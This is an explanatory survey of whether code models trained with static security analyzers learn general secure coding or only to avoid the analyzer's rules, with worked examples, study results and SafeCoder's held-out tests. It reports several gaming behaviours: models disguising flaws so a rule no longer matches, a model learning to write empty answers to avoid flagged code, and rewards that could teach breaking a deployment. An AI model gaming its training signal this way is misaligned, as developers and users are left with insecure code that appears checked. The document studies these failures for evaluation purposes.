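# Whether secure coding learned from one analyzer transfers to other analyzers and new vulnerability classes

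## Training a code model against a security analyzer

Large language models write a growing share of new software, and some of that code has security flaws that let an attacker read private data, run commands or take a service down. Developers can train a model further to write safer code, but this takes thousands of judgments about which programs are secure, and human experts are slow and expensive. Many projects therefore get the judgments from a static analyzer, such as CodeQL, Semgrep, Bandit or Bearer. A static analyzer looks for security flaws in source code without running it, by matching rules or tracing how data moves. A model's *training analyzer* is the analyzer whose judgments are used to train it.

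If the analyzer reports fewer flaws in the model's code after training, the model may have learned general secure-coding habits, such as keeping untrusted input separate from commands, or it may have learned only to avoid the patterns that analyzer flags. The analyzer's count does not show which happened. The difference matters because attackers can also exploit flaws the analyzer does not report.

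### How an analyzer finds a flaw

Researchers classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a product that can contribute to a vulnerability. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The catalogue groups related weaknesses, so SQL injection (CWE-89) falls under CWE-74 with other kinds of injection. SQL injection ranked second in the 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

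Here is a short Python program with that weakness:

```python
1  def find_orders(request):
2      owner = request.GET.get("owner")
3      query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = '" + owner + "'"
4      cursor.execute(query)
```

Line 2 reads a name from a web request, line 3 pastes it into a database query, and line 4 runs the query. With the name `alice` the program works as intended. But an attacker can send `x' OR 'a'='a`, a variant of an attack string in MITRE's *CWE-89*. The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command:

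```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since `'a'='a'` is always true, the database returns every customer's orders. The usual fix is a parameterized query, `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = %s", [owner])`, which keeps the name separate from the command, so the database treats the name only as data.

A pattern-matching rule can catch this program from line 3 alone. For example, rule *B608* in the open-source Python analyzer Bandit searches for SQL-like strings built by concatenation or formatting. It does not check where the inserted text comes from. If line 2 read `owner = "alice"`, no attacker could influence the query, but B608 would still flag line 3.

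CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, reports the same weakness only when user-provided data ends up in the query, according to GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*. It detects this through taint tracking, which GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) explains in terms of sources and sinks. A source is where outside data enters the program (line 2), and a sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if such data reaches it (line 4). CodeQL marks `owner` as tainted at line 2. The concatenation at line 3 creates a new string. Ordinary data-flow analysis would stop there because it follows only unchanged values, but taint tracking adds a step for string operations, so `query` becomes tainted as well. CodeQL reports the flaw when the tainted string reaches the sink at line 4. If line 2 used a constant, there would be no source and CodeQL would report nothing. It also reports nothing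 if the data first passes through a sanitizer, a function that makes the data harmless, provided that CodeQL recognizes the function.

Tracing data is more exact than matching strings, but it depends on how much of the program the analyzer can model. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user complained that Bandit had flagged a query-building function and CodeQL had not. A maintainer replied that the function only built and returned a string, which is harmless until something executes it. CodeQL also had no model of Pandas DataFrames, which was at least one reason for the missing alert. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* lists general gaps, including library functions whose source code is unavailable and behaviour that can't be determined without running the program.

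Two analyzers that both trace data can still differ in how far they follow it. Semgrep has taint rules too, but it describes its basic engine as working inside one function at a time. If a programmer moved line 4 into a helper function, that engine could lose track of the data where a whole-program analysis might still follow it. Other flaws consist of missing code. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing authorization check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Missing authorization ranked fourth in the 2025 ranking.

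### False alarms, misses and blind spots

An analyzer raises a false alarm when it flags a secure program, and it makes a miss when it passes a vulnerable one. Two ratios capture these errors:

precision = vulnerable programs flagged ÷ all programs flagged

recall = vulnerable programs flagged ÷ all vulnerable programs

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. The vulnerable programs that a given analyzer passes as clean make up its *blind spot*.

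A single analyzer rule can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined a CodeQL rule meant to detect careless checks of web addresses. The rule searches for particular string tests, such as Python's `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

Recall also depends heavily on the programs being analyzed. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), Semgrep and Bandit flagged 93.8% of one model's working but insecure programs on one set of tasks and 4.2% on another. The study's Bandit runs ignored low-confidence alerts, which is the level B608 assigns by default, so the same program can count as clean in one study and flagged in another because of the settings. A plausible overall pass rate also doesn't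 guarantee correct verdicts on individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep passed 60% of the samples and human assessment passed 61%, but the two agreed on only 65% of the individual programs.

### Three routes from the analyzer into the model

In this section, x is a coding task, y is a program, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model generates y when given x. A(y) is 1 if the analyzer flags y and 0 otherwise.

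The simplest route is to filter the examples. Developers collect or generate many programs, discard those that the analyzer flags, and train the model to imitate the rest. Training minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log p(y|x), summed over the pairs (x, y) with A(y) = 0

which raises the probability of the programs that survived the filter. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, took this route with CodeGuru, an Amazon analyzer with 131 documented detectors for Python. They sampled answers from a model, kept those that passed their checks, and trained on them. Analyzers shaped the exercises too. The team built its secure-coding tasks from snippets that an analyzer had confirmed as vulnerable, and only 7,288 of 91,974 collected snippets met that condition. Many of the rest were presumably harmless, but any flaw in the blind spot dropped out along with them, so the model got less practice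 on exactly the flaws that the filter would later let through.

Preference training works on pairs. For one task, developers take a program y⁺ that the analyzer passes and a program y⁻ that it flags, and they train the model to favour y⁺. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, describe earlier work that did this on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

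L = −Σ log σ( λ · [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, λ controls how close the new model must stay to p₀, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from y⁻ to y⁺, relative to p₀. If the two programs differ in only one line, the whole training signal comes from that difference.

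In reinforcement learning the model writes its own programs during training, and each program earns a score. A typical reward combines function and security:

R(x, y) = α · F(x, y) + β · (1 − A(y))

F measures how well the program works, such as the share of tests it passes, and α and β are weights. Training maximizes the average reward over the programs the model writes. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used this form with Bandit, setting α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 and replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded security score.

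In the reinforcement learning stage of PurpCode, the model writes several answers to the same task, and the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the analyzer gives every answer the same verdict, the security term cancels and the model learns nothing about security from that task. Sijwali and Saha had a related problem when they evaluated their models on 20 prompts each. Bandit flagged none of the programs, so every version of the model had a security score of 1.0, and the score could not be used to compare them.

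Liu and colleagues noticed that a model can also learn a shortcut to the reward, which is to write no code, since an empty answer contains no flaws. They then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to a refusal.

Training may entrench the flaws that its analyzer misses, even while it removes the others. The filter keeps code with such a flaw as an example to imitate, a preference pair can present it as the better answer, and the reward function gives it full reward.

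### What general habits and learned rules predict

Under the general-habits hypothesis, the model learns something broader from the analyzer's verdicts than the analyzer's rules. After enough corrected SQL queries, it keeps untrusted data out of commands of any kind. Under the learned-rules hypothesis, the model learns to avoid whatever triggers an alert. This may fix the flaw, since a parameterized query removes it along with the alert, or it may only hide the flaw by building the same dangerous query in a form the rule does not match. Most trained models probably do some of each. Evaluations need to measure *transfer*, meaning a fall in real vulnerabilities that the training analyzer cannot detect or that belong to weakness types the training did not cover.

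Code can trigger fewer analyzer alerts without becoming more secure. Lunghi and colleagues passed analyzer alerts to models while the models were writing code for RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks selected because analyzers had flagged a model's solution to each one. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in 12 of 12 comparisons. An independent judge, a language model that the team had checked against human labels, found a significant gain in programs that were both working and secure in only 2 of them. The models may have disguised flaws from the analyzers, but false alarms could also explain the gap, since the judge considered between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs safe to begin with, and clearing a false alarm does not improve security. The models also received no training in this experiment, so it does not show how large the gap would be for a model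 trained on the alerts.

The easiest way to check a trained model is to run a *held-out analyzer*, one not used in training, on the code it writes. If the model has learned general habits, this analyzer should report fewer problems of all kinds, including those the training analyzer misses. If it has learned only the training analyzer's rules, the drop should be limited to problems that both analyzers detect.

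Developers can also test on a *held-out weakness type*, which is a CWE or a whole family of CWEs left out of training. General secure-coding habits would explain why a model trained on SQL injection also writes fewer operating-system command injections (CWE-78). If the model had learned only the analyzer's rules for SQL injection, its rate of command injections should not change. But one analyzer rule can cover several CWEs. GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* lists one CodeQL rule about file paths under CWE-22, CWE-23 and CWE-36, among others, so a team that trained on CWE-22 and held out CWE-23 would be testing the model on a rule it had already practised.

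An *exploit test* runs the generated program and attacks it instead of reading its source. Peng and colleagues, for example, time a program to detect denial-of-service flaws and check the integrity of its data to detect SQL injection. Rewording the code to disguise a flaw doesn't hide it from such a test. If the model learned general secure habits, successful attacks should fall roughly in step with alerts. If it learned the analyzer's rules, successful attacks should fall less, or not at all if it only disguised its flaws.

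Exploit tests need to be paired with functional tests, because a program can pass an exploit test just by being unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues saw this on BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. One of their guidance methods cut the share of programs that were successfully attacked from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share of working programs also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, largely because the model followed an alert about the server's network address and cut the server off from its users. The *correct-and-secure rate*, the share of all generated programs that pass both the functional and the security tests, fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Dividing this rate by the share of working programs gives the *secure share of correct programs*, the share of programs passing the functional tests that also pass the security tests. It barely changed, from 59.0%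 to 59.6%, so the apparent gain in security came almost entirely from broken programs.

Human reviewers can consider what a program is for, so they can notice a missing check that no rule describes. They should find fewer such flaws in code that the analyzer passes if the model has learned secure coding habits than if it has learned only the analyzer's rules. However, reviewers' verdicts are noisy. Two software engineers with 8 and 7 years of experience labelled the same 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues and agreed on 33.

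### A worked example with 1,000 programs

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are vulnerable. Analyzer A flags 200 of the vulnerable programs and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The 200 vulnerable programs it misses are its blind spot. Its clean rate, the share of all programs it does not flag, is 80%.

Developers now train two copies of the model against A. The rule-only copy removes all 200 flaws that A flags but leaves those in A's blind spot. The habit-learning copy halves flaws of every kind, leaving 100 that A can flag and 100 in the blind spot. Both copies write 200 vulnerable programs, but A scores the rule-only copy 100% clean and the habit-learning copy 90%, so anyone comparing them by A's score would think the rule-only copy safer. If the rule-only copy had disguised its 200 flaws instead of fixing them, its score would still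 be 100%, but all 400 programs would be vulnerable.

A second analyzer seems like the obvious remedy. Analyzer B, which was not used in training, also flags 200 of the original vulnerable programs. A flags 150 of these and misses the other 50.

| | Before training | Rule-only model | Habit-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged by A | 200 | 0 | 100 |
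| A's clean rate | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Flagged by B | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Flagged by both A and B | 150 | 0 | 75 |
| Flagged by B, missed by A | 50 | 50 | 25 |

B's findings fall by 75% for the rule-only model and by 50% for the habit-learning model. The held-out analyzer gives the same wrong ranking as A because A also flags three quarters of what B flags. In general, if A also flags a share s of B's original findings, a model that learned only A's rules can cut B's count by s. With an overlap of 75%, a 60% fall in B's findings is therefore no evidence of transfer.

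Real analyzers can overlap more than that. When Lunghi and colleagues guided DeepSeek-V4.1-flash with Semgrep's alerts on RiskyPy, the flag rates of Semgrep and Bandit both fell from 90.0% to 31.1%. The two tools share rules for the most common patterns in the team's benchmarks, such as calls to `eval` and unsafe XML parsing, and the team treats a fall in Bandit's alerts as weak evidence that the guidance generalizes.

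In the worked example, the models differ only on the 50 programs that B flags and A misses. The rule-only model still writes all 50, while the habit-learning model writes 25. A study that rescans its model's code with a second analyzer therefore has to report separately the vulnerabilities that only the second analyzer finds. Both analyzers miss another 150 of the original 400 vulnerable programs, so measuring how training affected those requires exploit tests or human review.

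## What analyzers miss in AI-written code

Two 2026 studies measured how many flaws analyzers miss in code from models that had not been trained with an analyzer. One relied on human reviewers to find the vulnerabilities, while the other used security tests, live attacks and a language model as judge.

### Human labels for 1,080 programs

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Ehsan Firouzi and Mohammad Ghafari examined 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, ten for each of 108 tasks. GPT-4o had criticized and revised its own code, which earlier work had found to give the most secure results. Each task targets one CWE, and two trained reviewers, a PhD student and a master's student, labelled the programs for that weakness only. One reviewer read every program, and the other independently read one per task. Their Cohen's kappa, which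 measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. The last two rows below follow from the published recall and precision.

| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Programs passed as clean | 60% | 80% |
| Recall | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Vulnerable programs missed, of about 421 | 194 | 278 |
| Secure programs flagged, of about 659 | 210 | 71 |

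Semgrep's count of clean programs is close to the human count because its errors nearly cancel, even though 404 of its individual verdicts are wrong. It counts 194 vulnerable programs as clean and flags 210 clean ones as vulnerable, so its total is 659 + 194 − 210 = 643 clean programs, or 60%.

On these figures, Semgrep correctly classifies 63% of the programs and CodeQL 68%. Firouzi and Ghafari report 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, but their CodeQL figure seems inconsistent with the recall and precision they report. A tool that never raised an alert would be correct for 61% of the programs.

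CodeQL also has low recall on other sets of programs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, measured a recall of 0.38 on 800 reference programs, half of them vulnerable, and 0.33 on 142 AI-written Python programs with human labels.

The reviewers checked each program only for the target CWE, so a program they labelled secure may contain another flaw, and at least 39% of the programs are vulnerable. Both analyzers also raised many alerts about other weaknesses, which nobody verified, so some apparent false alarms may be real flaws.

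CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep caught 54%. Both flagged 30%, so together they caught 58% and missed 42%. Semgrep caught about 88% of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught, but CodeQL caught only 56% of those that Semgrep caught. A model that learned only Semgrep's rules could therefore cut CodeQL's real findings by about 88%, while one that learned only CodeQL's rules could cut Semgrep's by only 56%.

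One of the programs that neither tool flagged checks a web address before redirecting the user to it. The check is in the right place but is flawed. Its regular expression is supposed to restrict redirects to `example.com`, but it may let `https://example.com@evil.com` through. Browsers treat the text before the @ sign as a username and go to `evil.com`.

### Three benchmarks, near to and far from the rules

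Lunghi and colleagues measured recall on three Python benchmarks, chosen for how closely analyzer alerts match real insecurity. They used three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and counted only programs that worked.

RiskyPy is closest to the analyzers' rules. To build it, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks that combine up to three risky activities, such as running shell commands or querying a database. They kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged GPT-4o-mini's solution. If neither analyzer flagged the solution, their pipeline reworded the task to encourage riskier choices and tried again, up to three times.

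Because of this selection, the benchmark omits vulnerabilities that the analyzers miss. The risky activities included authentication and authorization, yet the findings include no cases of missing authorization (CWE-862) or cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a malicious page makes a user's browser send requests the user did not intend. Training tasks built from analyzer alerts are likely to have the same gaps.

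SecEvalPlus matches the rules much less closely. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes it as 140 tasks, ten for each of 14 weakness types, with tests that run the program to check both function and security. Some of these weaknesses, such as building a shell command from user input, are easy to see in source code, but many have no syntactic pattern for an analyzer to match.

On the third benchmark, BaxBench, the most frequent alert contradicts the specification.

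On SecEvalPlus, 62–87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model, and the analyzers flagged only 4.2–5.6% of those failing programs. On BaxBench, they flagged 32.4% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's exploitable programs. On RiskyPy, whose tasks were picked because they trigger the analyzers, they flagged 80–94% of the insecure programs but still missed 6–20%.

RiskyPy's security labels come from a language-model judge, so its figures are less reliable than those from executed tests. But the low recall on SecEvalPlus does not depend on a judge, and it is a reason not to use these two analyzers as the only source of security labels.

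Analyzers sometimes miss entire types of weakness. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had an AI agent look for flaws and write exploits in 654 Python files that Bandit and Semgrep had both passed. The agent confirmed exploits in 83 files. The confirmed flaws included 15 uses of a predictable random-number generator (CWE-338), 9 weak password hashes (CWE-916) and 6 missing authorization checks. Neither analyzer had reported any of these three types in the full collection of 1,355 files.

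The overall rate of 83 in 654 is weak evidence about ordinary code, since 88% of the confirmations came from one adversarial dataset. The same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, so the two steps are likely to share errors.

Analyzer counts can mislead even when comparing two sources of code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by people and by language models. The AI-written programs set off sanitizers, which detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs, at 3.6 times the rate of the human-written ones. The static analyzer Cppcheck flagged 33–46% of the AI-written programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human-written ones. Another static tool, clang-tidy, flagged the human code far more often. From the static results alone, the AI-written code would seem at least as safe as the human code.

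### What models do with an alert

Lunghi and colleagues also tested whether alerts help a model write better code by comparing seven strategies. Two of them, an unguided baseline and Self-Refine, use no analyzer. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its own program. The other five use Semgrep or Bandit, either to interrupt the model while it writes or to prompt repeated rewrites afterwards.

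In the Steering strategy, a control program runs Semgrep after each line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted a model this way, and only six did so ten or more times for any model, so the feedback was mostly about a few patterns.

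The team then compared each program with the one the model had written without guidance. The table shows the number of cases across all three benchmarks. Each case is a pair of one program and one rule that interrupted it.

| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 354 | 320 | 106 |
| Alert gone, program now works and is secure | 64 | 15 | 1 |
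| Working program broken | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Alert gone, program works but is insecure | 28 | 20 | 9 |

In most of the remaining cases the alert stayed or the original program had been secure all along.

We would expect a model that learns to avoid alerts to produce programs like the ones that stopped triggering an alert but stayed insecure. These programs don't prove that the model hid anything, though. The team judged whole programs, so a model may have properly fixed the flagged flaw and left an unrelated one.

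Whether a model fixed or broke a program depended a good deal on the kind of repair. One Semgrep rule flags Python's standard XML parser, and the usual fix is to switch to a safer library with nearly the same interface. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2. Another rule flags `eval`, which runs a piece of text as Python code. A calculator that uses `eval` to evaluate what the user types needs a new way to interpret formulas once `eval` is gone. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B, the weaker model, solved 2 of 63 and broke 23; it could often remove the flagged call but could not rebuild what had depended on it.

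Models also obeyed alerts that they should have ignored, which Lunghi and colleagues call *overcompliance*. The alert that led models to cut BaxBench servers off from their users is the main example. The specification requires each server to accept connections from outside its container. In a Python web framework this can look like the first line below, and a model that follows Semgrep's alert typically writes something like the second:

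```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)
```

A server bound to `0.0.0.0` accepts connections on every network interface, while one bound to `127.0.0.1` accepts them only from the same machine. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they still removed the required `0.0.0.0` in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had fired and the original program worked. FDSP, a strategy that asks the model for repairs until Bandit reports no issues, cut DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working programs on BaxBench from 65.9% to 2.4% because it rewrote this address.

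The models did not act on every alert. When Semgrep flagged web requests whose address the program computes at run time, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases. Many RiskyPy tasks require such requests.

These models were given alerts in a prompt, whereas in training an alert affects the model only through the score. A reward can still produce the same mistake. Suppose a reward uses the weights from SecureCodeRL, 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, with a yes-or-no security verdict. The correct server works but triggers the alert, so it scores 0.6. If the functional tests connect from outside, the unreachable server fails them all and scores 0.4, so training favours the correct one. But if the tests call the program's functions directly, the unreachable server passes and scores 1.0, and training would teach the model to break the deployment.

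### How the errors limit training

The measured error rates show roughly what an analyzer filter does to a training set. Let v be the share of programs that are vulnerable before filtering, r the analyzer's recall and p its precision. The analyzer catches a share v·r of all programs as truly vulnerable, and since these are a fraction p of everything it flags, it flags v·r/p in total. Vulnerable programs amounting to v(1 − r) slip through. Among the programs that survive the filter, then,

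vulnerable share = v(1 − r) ÷ (1 − v·r/p)

If p equals v, the flagged programs are as likely to be vulnerable as the average program, and the formula gives v however high the recall. The filter makes the data safer only if precision exceeds the original share of vulnerable programs.

| Programs and filter | Vulnerable before | Discarded | Vulnerable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Semgrep | 39% | 40% | 30% |
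| GPT-4o, CodeQL | 39% | 20% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 27.3% |

The filter has almost no effect on SecEvalPlus and makes the BaxBench data very slightly worse. It helps most on RiskyPy, but there it discards nine in ten programs, including 99 that the judge rated secure.

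Preference pairs contain the same errors. Suppose developers randomly pair GPT-4o programs that Semgrep passed with ones it flagged, and prefer the passed ones. In about 36% of the pairs, the preferred program is secure and the rejected one is vulnerable. In about 14%, the preferred program is vulnerable and the rejected one is secure. In the rest, both are secure or both are vulnerable. Real pairs share a task, which would change these numbers, but much of the training signal would probably still have little to do with security.

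An analyzer's errors are mostly systematic, because a rule that misses a pattern misses it every time. A model can average out random label errors over many examples and end up more accurate than its labels, but more data doesn't correct a consistent error. If two programs differ only in a flaw the analyzer can't detect, they get the same verdict, so the verdict can't teach the model to prefer the secure one. Any improvement on such flaws has to come from generalization.

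Better rules would let analyzers catch more vulnerabilities. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested CodeQL on 176 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Its standard queries reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.073, while queries that an AI agent wrote for each vulnerability reached 0.7 on the same engine. But the agent worked from a description of the vulnerability and its patch, so someone has to find the flaw first.

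### Whether a narrow signal can trigger wider knowledge

Training a model with an analyzer may also help it avoid vulnerabilities that the analyzer misses. Models have already been trained on a great deal of text about security, so the analyzer's feedback may do more to make them apply that knowledge than to teach them anything new, and that knowledge could cover vulnerabilities the analyzer has no rules for.

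Lunghi and colleagues' control gives this some support. On RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's correct-and-secure rate from 52.5% to 64.4%. Self-Refine raised it to 63.5% without an analyzer, so the model's existing training was enough for most of that gain. Self-Refine did not help the Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 34.7% to 25.6%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

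Firouzi and Ghafari saw something similar with the faulty redirect. GPT-4o often presented that code as secure, but when they mentioned "open redirect risks", it found and fixed the remaining problem.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that CodeQL detected none of 90 flaws that a competing tool had formally proved, while the models that wrote the code recognized 70 of 89 when asked to review it. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the competing tool. The review result is weak evidence that the models could tell secure code from vulnerable code, because every program they reviewed was vulnerable and a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%.

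Xu and colleagues tested more carefully what a reminder has to contain. With a general instruction to write secure code, four open-weight models produced safe programs 33.9% of the time. When the prompt instead named up to three CWEs that another model had selected as relevant to the task, with no explanation or advice, the rate rose to 88.0%. With detailed guidance on randomly chosen CWEs, it was only 44.2%.

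A small language model did the scoring, and its labels had matched human labels on 84% of AI-written samples. The benefit was smaller in tests that run the code. On CWEval, the share of tasks where at least one of ten attempts was both correct and secure rose from 61.9% with the general instruction to 69.6% with the team's full guidance.

I think these results support half of the objection. Capable models know more about security than their default code shows, so an analyzer doesn't have to teach them everything. But the reminder worked far better when it named the right weakness, and an analyzer's alerts never name the weaknesses it can't detect. Training, unlike a prompt that affects one answer, also changes how the model approaches every task, so a model corrected often enough on SQL queries might become more careful with passwords too. Finding out would require training a model on some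 weakness types and testing it on others, which prompting experiments don't do.

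## SafeCoder on weakness types absent from its training

SafeCoder is a method for training code models on secure and vulnerable versions of the same function. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, used CodeQL to collect more than a third of SafeCoder's training data, then tested the trained models on weakness types missing from that data. Only one of the four models they tested this way improved noticeably.

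The study trained six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, all now outdated. Their absolute scores don't show how current models would perform, but the difference between their results on trained and held-out weakness types is still informative.

The rest of the data came from SVEN, an earlier method by two of the same researchers (He and Vechev, 2023, *Large Language Models for Code*). SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains two short prefixes, which are sequences of vectors that the model processes before the user's prompt. One steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. He and Vechev picked 803 training pairs by hand from public vulnerability fixes, because existing datasets were full of edits unrelated to security. The pairs cover nine CWEs in Python and C/C++. The secure prefix raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's programs that passed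 CodeQL's checks from 59.1% to 92.3%.

### From 145 million commits to 465 samples

Picking fixes by hand is slow, so He and colleagues automated it. They started with 145 million GitHub commits (recorded changes to a project) and kept the small ones whose messages contained keywords for a particular CWE, which left about 150,000. They then ran CodeQL on each project as it stood before and after the change. The analysis worked for about 25,000 projects, and most of the others failed because of missing dependencies.

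A commit counted as a verified fix if CodeQL reported a given type of weakness before the change and none of that type afterwards. This produced 1,211 samples. The team cut samples from two overrepresented CWEs and removed a few that CodeQL had probably misjudged, leaving 465 samples across 23 CWEs and six programming languages. Adding SVEN's pairs brought the total to 1,268 samples across 25 CWEs.

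As with PurpCode's training tasks, this step leaves out flaws that the analyzer misses, because a fix counts as verified only if CodeQL reported the original flaw. SafeCoder also trained on SVEN's hand-picked pairs, which don't have this restriction, so it learned only partly from the analyzer.

### Training on the changed tokens

One training pair asks for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The two versions differ only in the length of the key:

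```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
```

SafeCoder trains the model only on the tokens (short pieces of text) that differ between the two versions. Let y⁺ be the secure program, y⁻ the vulnerable one, and mₜ a mask that is 1 if the token at position t belongs to the changed code and 0 otherwise. The model minimizes two losses:

L_sec = −Σ mₜ · log p(y⁺ₜ | x, earlier tokens of y⁺)

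L_vul = −Σ mₜ · log( 1 − p(y⁻ₜ | x, earlier tokens of y⁻) )

The first loss raises the probability of the secure tokens. The second, called an unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the vulnerable ones. Suppose `1024` is a single vulnerable token and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after `bits=`. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3. If training cuts the probability to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.1.

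Masks restrict the security losses to changed code, which makes up about 9% of the tokens in the new samples. Both the masks and the unlikelihood loss helped. StarCoder-1B scored 92.1 on security with the full method, 79.9 without the masks and 87.0 without the unlikelihood loss. But the masks also narrow what the model is taught about security. In the RSA pair, the security losses apply only to the number that changed.

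The same training run includes ordinary instruction tuning, which trains the model on thousands of examples unrelated to security so that it learns to follow requests.

### Trained and held-out types

He et al. gave each model 60 tasks covering the trained types and sampled 100 programs per task. They dropped programs that did not parse or compile, then used CodeQL to check the rest for the task's target CWE. The scores below are the percentages of checked programs that passed. The baseline is the same model after ordinary instruction tuning alone.

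| Model | Trained types, ordinary tuning | Trained types, SafeCoder | Held-out types, ordinary tuning | Held-out types, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 | 92.1 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 | 91.2 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Phi-2 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 89.6 | 57.7 | 67.4 |

The mean gain is about 25 points on trained types and 1.6 on held-out types. Without Mistral-7B, the held-out mean is slightly negative.

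He et al. (2024) concluded that SafeCoder does not generalize strongly across CWEs. *SecPI* (2026) cited this work when stating that no earlier method of this kind had shown strong generalization across them.

### How much fifteen tasks can show

The held-out test has only 15 tasks, all in Python, covering ten CWEs. If a model goes from always failing one task to always passing it, its average rises by 6.7 points.

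He and colleagues published only the averages for this test. However, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, tested the released SafeCoder versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B on a larger benchmark that includes all ten types, again using CodeQL to check the code. This comparison is less exact because some of the tasks may differ and the baseline is the pretrained model before instruction tuning. The arrows below run from that baseline to SafeCoder.

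| Held-out type | Tasks in SafeCoder's test | CodeLlama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe redirects (CWE-20) | 2 | 75.0 → 50.5 | 61.0 → 75.0 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 1 | 88.0 → 84.2 | 88.8 → 82.0 |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 1 | 14.5 → 7.5 | 8.5 → 4.0 |
| XPath injection (CWE-643) | 1 | 96.0 → 98.0 | 94.0 → 85.0 |
| Untrusted regular expressions (CWE-777) | 2 | 4.5 → 7.5 | 3.0 → 32.0 |
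| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 2 | 47.5 → 10.5 | 24.5 → 8.5 |
| Revealing error messages (CWE-209) | 1 | 60.2 → 47.8 | 74.0 → 46.8 |
| Exposed debugging information (CWE-215) | 1 | 42.0 → 31.0 | 68.0 → 71.0 |
| Passwords stored in cleartext (CWE-312) | 1 | 58.0 → 63.0 | 45.0 → 85.0 |
| Hard-coded passwords (CWE-798) | 3 | 72.0 → 73.0 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

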